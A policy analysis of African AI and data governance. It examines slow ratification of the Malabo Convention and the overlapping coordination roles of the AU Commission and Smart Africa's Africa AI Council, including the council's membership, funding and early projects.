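All of this depends on governments, which have been slow to ratify the Malabo Convention, the AU treaty that would bind them. Mauritania's ratification in May 2023 was the fifteenth, the number needed to bring the treaty into force (Data Protection Africa, 2023). By October 2025, 16 of 55 states had ratified it, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025). The Youth Democracy Cohort (2026), which argues for ratification, puts the total at 20, which would still leave 35 states outside the treaty. Chatham House is the stronger source, and four more ratifications in about a year would be unusually fast for this treaty.

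Chatham House blames the design of the Convention, which combines electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity in one treaty. African governments have generally passed separate laws on data protection and cybersecurity. A country that accepts only two of the treaty's three parts can't ratify just those two.

Ratification figures exaggerate the legal gap, since many states that haven't ratified the Convention have their own data protection laws. But separate national laws are the problem the framework was meant to solve. Fifty-five countries make 1,485 possible pairs, and each pair may need its own decision on whether the two countries' data protections are adequate. *Cross-border data flows in Africa* (Musoni, Karkare and Teevan, 2024) found that national agendas, for example in Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique, don't match the AU's plans. Capacity is another obstacle, because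 an authority with no technical staff can't judge another country's safeguards, even if its own government has ratified the Convention.

Some African countries can start without waiting for all 55 governments to agree. Participants in a 2025 session recorded in the OpenID Foundation's *Sovereignty and Interoperable Digital Identity in DLDCs* (2025) recommended beginning with pilots between states that already have advanced systems, such as Benin and Ghana. SADX takes the same approach, and it doesn't have to wait for states to ratify the Malabo Convention. The African Union's (2024) July status list shows that Benin signed the Convention in 2015 but had not ratified it. The AfCFTA is also starting small, with a programme on identity, payments and data exchange in Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco, according to Biometric Update's *Nigeria, Kenya, Morocco selected for AfCFTA digital identity and DPI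 rollout*. Its digital trade protocol has an annex on cross-border data transfers, according to ENA's *Africa is taking a giant leap in digital trade*. Unlike the Data Policy Framework, that annex could bind the states that ratify it.

Starting small seems right, but so far the argument for it rests on plans, not results. It could also backfire if SADX, the AfCFTA programme and the Central African bloc each settle on different technical standards and tests of adequacy. A developer could then face a few incompatible groups instead of 55 incompatible countries. The AU could reduce that risk by adopting its two drafts before the pilots expand.

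## Who coordinates AI governance in Africa, and where do the two bodies overlap?

The AU Commission is formally responsible for coordinating AI policy across Africa. In 2025, Smart Africa gave much the same job to its own body, the Africa AI Council. So far, there is little public evidence that either is coordinating policy.

### What the AU has set up

Under the Continental AI Strategy, the Commission has an "oversight and coordinating role" in a high-level mechanism of member states, regional economic communities and AU organs. The mechanism is meant to help African governments act together on AI and carry more weight in global talks, which the Commission leads for Africa. The African Union planned several expert bodies as well. Their status in late 2026 varies a lot:

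- High-level mechanism: it apparently did not exist in May 2025, when an AU policy dialogue in Addis Ababa called for "a Continental AI Governance Mechanism". No later record of one has surfaced.
- Advisory Board on AI: it would research ways to govern AI and give policymakers technical help. The AU meant to create it in 2025 or 2026, but no record of it has surfaced.
- AI Ethics Board: no record of this independent board has surfaced either.
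- Expert group on peace and security: a group with this task exists under another name.
- AI fund and centre of excellence: the AU had set up neither by April 2026.

The Commission may have created some of these without much publicity, so a missing record is only weak evidence.

The African Union refers to a five-year implementation plan for the Strategy, but no published version has been found. The Commission's chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, spoke at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025, and the African Union (2025) wrote in its press release that it was supporting member states "through its five-year Implementation Plan", as if the plan were already in use. Most of the tasks in the press release repeat the Strategy's requests, such as writing national strategies and keeping specialists in Africa. Governments may have a private copy of the plan, but outsiders can't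 check the AU's progress against it. AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa* covers the same years, 2025 to 2030, though the Strategy makes the Commission responsible for the plan.

According to the press release, 22 of the 35 countries interested in AU help with the Data Policy Framework were receiving that help.

The AU does have an Advisory Group on AI. In a March 2025 speech, the Commission's chairperson traced it to a June 2024 meeting of the Peace and Security Council, the AU organ that deals with conflicts, a month before ministers adopted the Strategy (African Union, 2025). The group has nine members, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*. Itodo, who runs the civic organisation Yiaga Africa, now chairs it. The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* describes a four-year term, a report every six months and a remit that includes elections, cybersecurity,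 misinformation and the ethics of military AI. This remit closely matches that of the Strategy's expert group on peace and security, but is much narrower than that of the Advisory Board, which was supposed to help governments with AI policy in general.

### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa announced the Africa AI Council in February 2025 (TechAfrica News, 2025). It planned to present the 15 members at the Kigali summit in April, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. But on 3 April it announced only that its steering committee had approved the council's creation, according to Njoya's *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* (2025). The committee told the secretariat to consult member states and come back with a plan for running the council. Smart Africa named the members in November, after a call for nominations drew more than 400 applications from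 people of 57 nationalities.

Descriptions of the council's job differ. CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* reports that in April the steering committee wanted it to "spearhead continental coordination" on computing, data, skills, uses of AI and policy. The November press release, which allAfrica carried, gives it the more modest mandate of making "strategic, actionable recommendations", so it could coordinate governments only if they chose to follow its advice. By December 2026 Africapreneurs was reporting that the council "leads and coordinates" AI strategies and governance at continental level.

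#### Who sits on it and who pays

Seven members are ICT ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. Smart Africa calls the other eight independent:

- Four work for companies: Google, Microsoft, the telecoms operator Orange and the AI firm InstaDeep.
- One directs the Gates Foundation's work in Africa.
- Two come from research: Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub.
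- One runs Tunisie Haut Débit, a Tunisian media company.

"Independent" here can only mean independent of governments. Microsoft's member is its head of government affairs for Africa, a job that normally includes lobbying ministers like those who hold the other seats. Google and Microsoft also sell AI services that African governments might buy or regulate. The press release mentions no rules on conflicts of interest. The two companies do know a great deal about computing and cloud services, though, and the other eleven members outnumber their representatives.

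No AU Commission official has a seat. Nor does South Africa's government, although it led Smart Africa's AI Blueprint.

The Gates Foundation paid for the council's early planning and gained a seat on it. ITWeb Africa reported, without giving an amount, that Qhala, a Kenyan company, raised the money from the foundation to help Smart Africa write the council's strategic plan. Qhala and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a technology policy centre, were also to help design the council's secretariat.

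#### What it has done

The Africa AI Council first met in person at the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. In *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting*, Wolfenden (2026) reported "progress on coordinated policy approaches", training and partnerships, but no specific decision.

A more concrete project followed on 5 March 2026, when Smart Africa announced a partnership with the American company MeetKai to build AI infrastructure and technical skills in five African countries, with the council overseeing the pilot. MeetKai's system is supposed to run digital public services and applications in local languages, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Smart Africa, MeetKai Launch Sovereign AI Infrastructure Pilot in Five African Countries* (2026). The council may find it hard to oversee one supplier's project while also giving governments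 neutral advice on which supplier to choose.

The council has six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. The new AI Leaders Collective will bring in officials, researchers and companies to help these groups in short "sprints", each on one question. For example, the data group might ask how several countries could pool speech recordings in a shared language. Smart Africa has not said when the first sprint will start or how it will choose participants.

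### What the AU did in 2026

In 2026, the AU took its main steps on AI through its own institutions. At its February summit, the Assembly named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's Champion for AI and Digital Health, a role in which he promotes these subjects among fellow heads of state and government. Smart Africa has a different leader, Kagame, who has long chaired its board.

On 17 February the Commission signed its memorandum with Google. The priorities are infrastructure, skills, research, start-ups and responsible AI policy, which are close to the themes of Smart Africa's working groups. According to the African Union, Google also announced AI training for African public officials and free access to Gemini Pro and NotebookLM, and aims to train three million students and teachers by 2030. Besides its partnership with the Commission, Google has a seat on the Africa AI Council.

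The African Union Peace and Security Council discussed AI again on 16 April. In its *Communiqué* (2026), it asks the Commission to speed up work on an African fund for AI infrastructure and start-ups, and to finish a common African position on AI's effects on peace, democracy and development. It also asks the Commission to explore a centre of excellence and gradually add AI tools to the AU's conflict early warning system. The Council credits the Advisory Group with progress on a policy brief. Neither this communiqué nor the African Union communiqué from the May 2025 dialogue mentions Smart Africa or the Africa AI Council.

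One passage of the April communiqué favours industrial policies that support data localisation, technology transfer and disclosure of source code. The AU Data Policy Framework is much more cautious about localisation. A ministry could therefore cite one AU text to justify keeping data in the country and another to justify letting most of it leave.

Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, warn of this kind of fragmentation inside the AU, where several institutions have started AI initiatives. They want one AI governance framework for the whole Union, based on existing African law on human rights, data protection and cybersecurity. They also suggest that the Peace and Security Council deal with biometric surveillance and facial recognition. That would reopen a subject that the Strategy's drafters had recommended regulating, before they dropped the recommendation in 2024.

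### Other African AI bodies and plans

The Africa Declaration on AI of April 2025 has the support of 49 of the AU's 55 member states, according to IT-Online. Smart Africa has fewer member countries. African ICT ministers later cited the Declaration alongside the Continental AI Strategy at a forum in Cape Town hosted by South Africa's communications department and the African Telecommunications Union. The ministers called for joint investment in computing power, local-language models and skills.

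The regional blocs are writing AI plans too. Ministers from the East African Community adopted an AI declaration in Kigali on 1 April 2026 (TechAfrica News, 2026), and by November a draft regional AI strategy was before the bloc's ministers (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*). This fits the regional governance tier in the AU Strategy, but a Kenyan official may soon have to follow national, regional and continental strategies as well as any recommendations from the Africa AI Council.

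A newer body, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, has a confusingly similar name. Njaaga reported in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that the council plans to advise governments on public participation, local languages, data ownership and risks to democracy.

### Where the work overlaps

The table compares what the AU and Smart Africa have taken on with what they have done. The last column is a judgement based on the public record.

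| Function | Who has the job on paper | Who is doing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to governments | AU Commission, AUDA-NEPAD and the proposed Advisory Board; Africa AI Council | AUDA-NEPAD gives technical help; the Africa AI Council has working groups | Duplicated |
| Coordination | AU Commission; Africa AI Council | Both hold meetings; no joint programme has surfaced | Duplicated on paper, mostly undone |
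| Investment | AU Commission, through a fund; the investment working group | Smart Africa has a five-country pilot; the AU fund was still pending in April 2026 | Mostly undone |
| Skills | Governments and the AU Commission; the talent working group | The AU works with Google; Smart Africa trains officials | Duplicated, with little harm |
| Data | AU Commission; the data working group | The AU drafts rules; Smart Africa prepares an identity exchange | Shared |
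| Safety | AU Commission and its planned expert bodies; no dedicated Smart Africa group | The AU Advisory Group covers peace and security | Mostly undone |
| Global representation | AU Commission | The Commission is preparing a common position; Smart Africa appears at international events | Mainly the AU's, unfinished |

Duplication between the AU and Smart Africa matters most when they advise governments. Suppose a small ICT ministry wants to write rules for buying AI systems. It could ask AUDA-NEPAD for help, wait for the AU's promised model legislation, or take the question to Smart Africa's governance working group. Having two sources of advice can be useful, especially if one is slow. But if they recommend different contract terms, the few staff who needed help must also decide which advice to follow.

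Some of the planned products also overlap. The AU wants an index of each country's readiness for AI, while Qhala has been working on an AI talent readiness index. Qhala has also been preparing a framework for a pan-African AI research centre, and a year later the Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to explore an African centre of excellence. These projects could complement each other, since a talent index could supply part of a wider readiness index. There is no known agreement to combine them.

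Duplicated training is less harmful, because Africa has far more officials, teachers and students who need training than Google and Smart Africa can reach together.

Both organisations are short of money. AU Commissioner Lerato Mataboge said in May 2025 that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of AI start-up funding in the first quarter of that year, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025). An AU fund could direct money to the other 51 countries, but no such fund exists yet. Smart Africa's pilot would reach five countries at most.

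The largest gap is in safety. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) urged the Africa AI Council to convene a temporary working group on AI safety. They expect the risks from advanced AI to be disproportionately severe in Africa and want the region to develop its own experts. None of the council's six working groups focuses on safety, though the governance group could take it on. The AU's Advisory Group deals with disinformation, cyberattacks and military uses of AI. Neither body appears to be responsible for testing powerful models before African governments rely on them.

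The African Union Commission's lead is clearest in representing Africa globally. Participants from over 40 African countries recognised that lead at the May 2025 dialogue. Smart Africa can bring ministers and companies to an international conference, but it has no evident mandate to negotiate for the continent.

### Rival centres or a division of labour?

The public documents support two different readings. In the first, Africa is acquiring two rival centres of AI policy. This is an inference, since Dersso and Habu's warning concerns the AU's own institutions, not Smart Africa. But both organisations describe themselves as continental coordinators, and 13 African states are outside Smart Africa. Companies also have a more direct route into Smart Africa than into the AU, through votes on its steering committee and seats on its AI council. A firm that disliked an AU proposal on source code,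 for example, could argue for a softer one at Smart Africa. In July 2026 Smart Africa again described itself as endorsed by the AU, according to allAfrica's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to Speak At Pan African AI Summit* (2026). That fairly describes the AU's 2014 decision, but it doesn't settle which of the two should coordinate AI policy.

When Smart Africa announced the council, it promised to work "in synergy with ongoing national and continental efforts", ITWeb Africa reported. This could mean that the AU would supply the political mandate of 55 governments, while Smart Africa would move faster with companies and a few willing countries. That division is an inference, because Smart Africa's statement does not assign tasks to either side.

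Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the ITU together led the selection of the council's members, which is the best evidence for cooperation. The Commission would probably not have helped if it saw the council as a hostile rival. The AU commissioner's seat on Smart Africa's board gives the two organisations another regular point of contact.

The evidence that Smart Africa is faster is weaker. It took nine months to name the council's members after announcing the council, and about a year to hold the first in-person meeting. The MeetKai partnership soon followed, but no results from the pilot have appeared. For now, the more favourable reading is plausible mainly because the two organisations have worked together on appointments. They have yet to show they can divide the work that follows.
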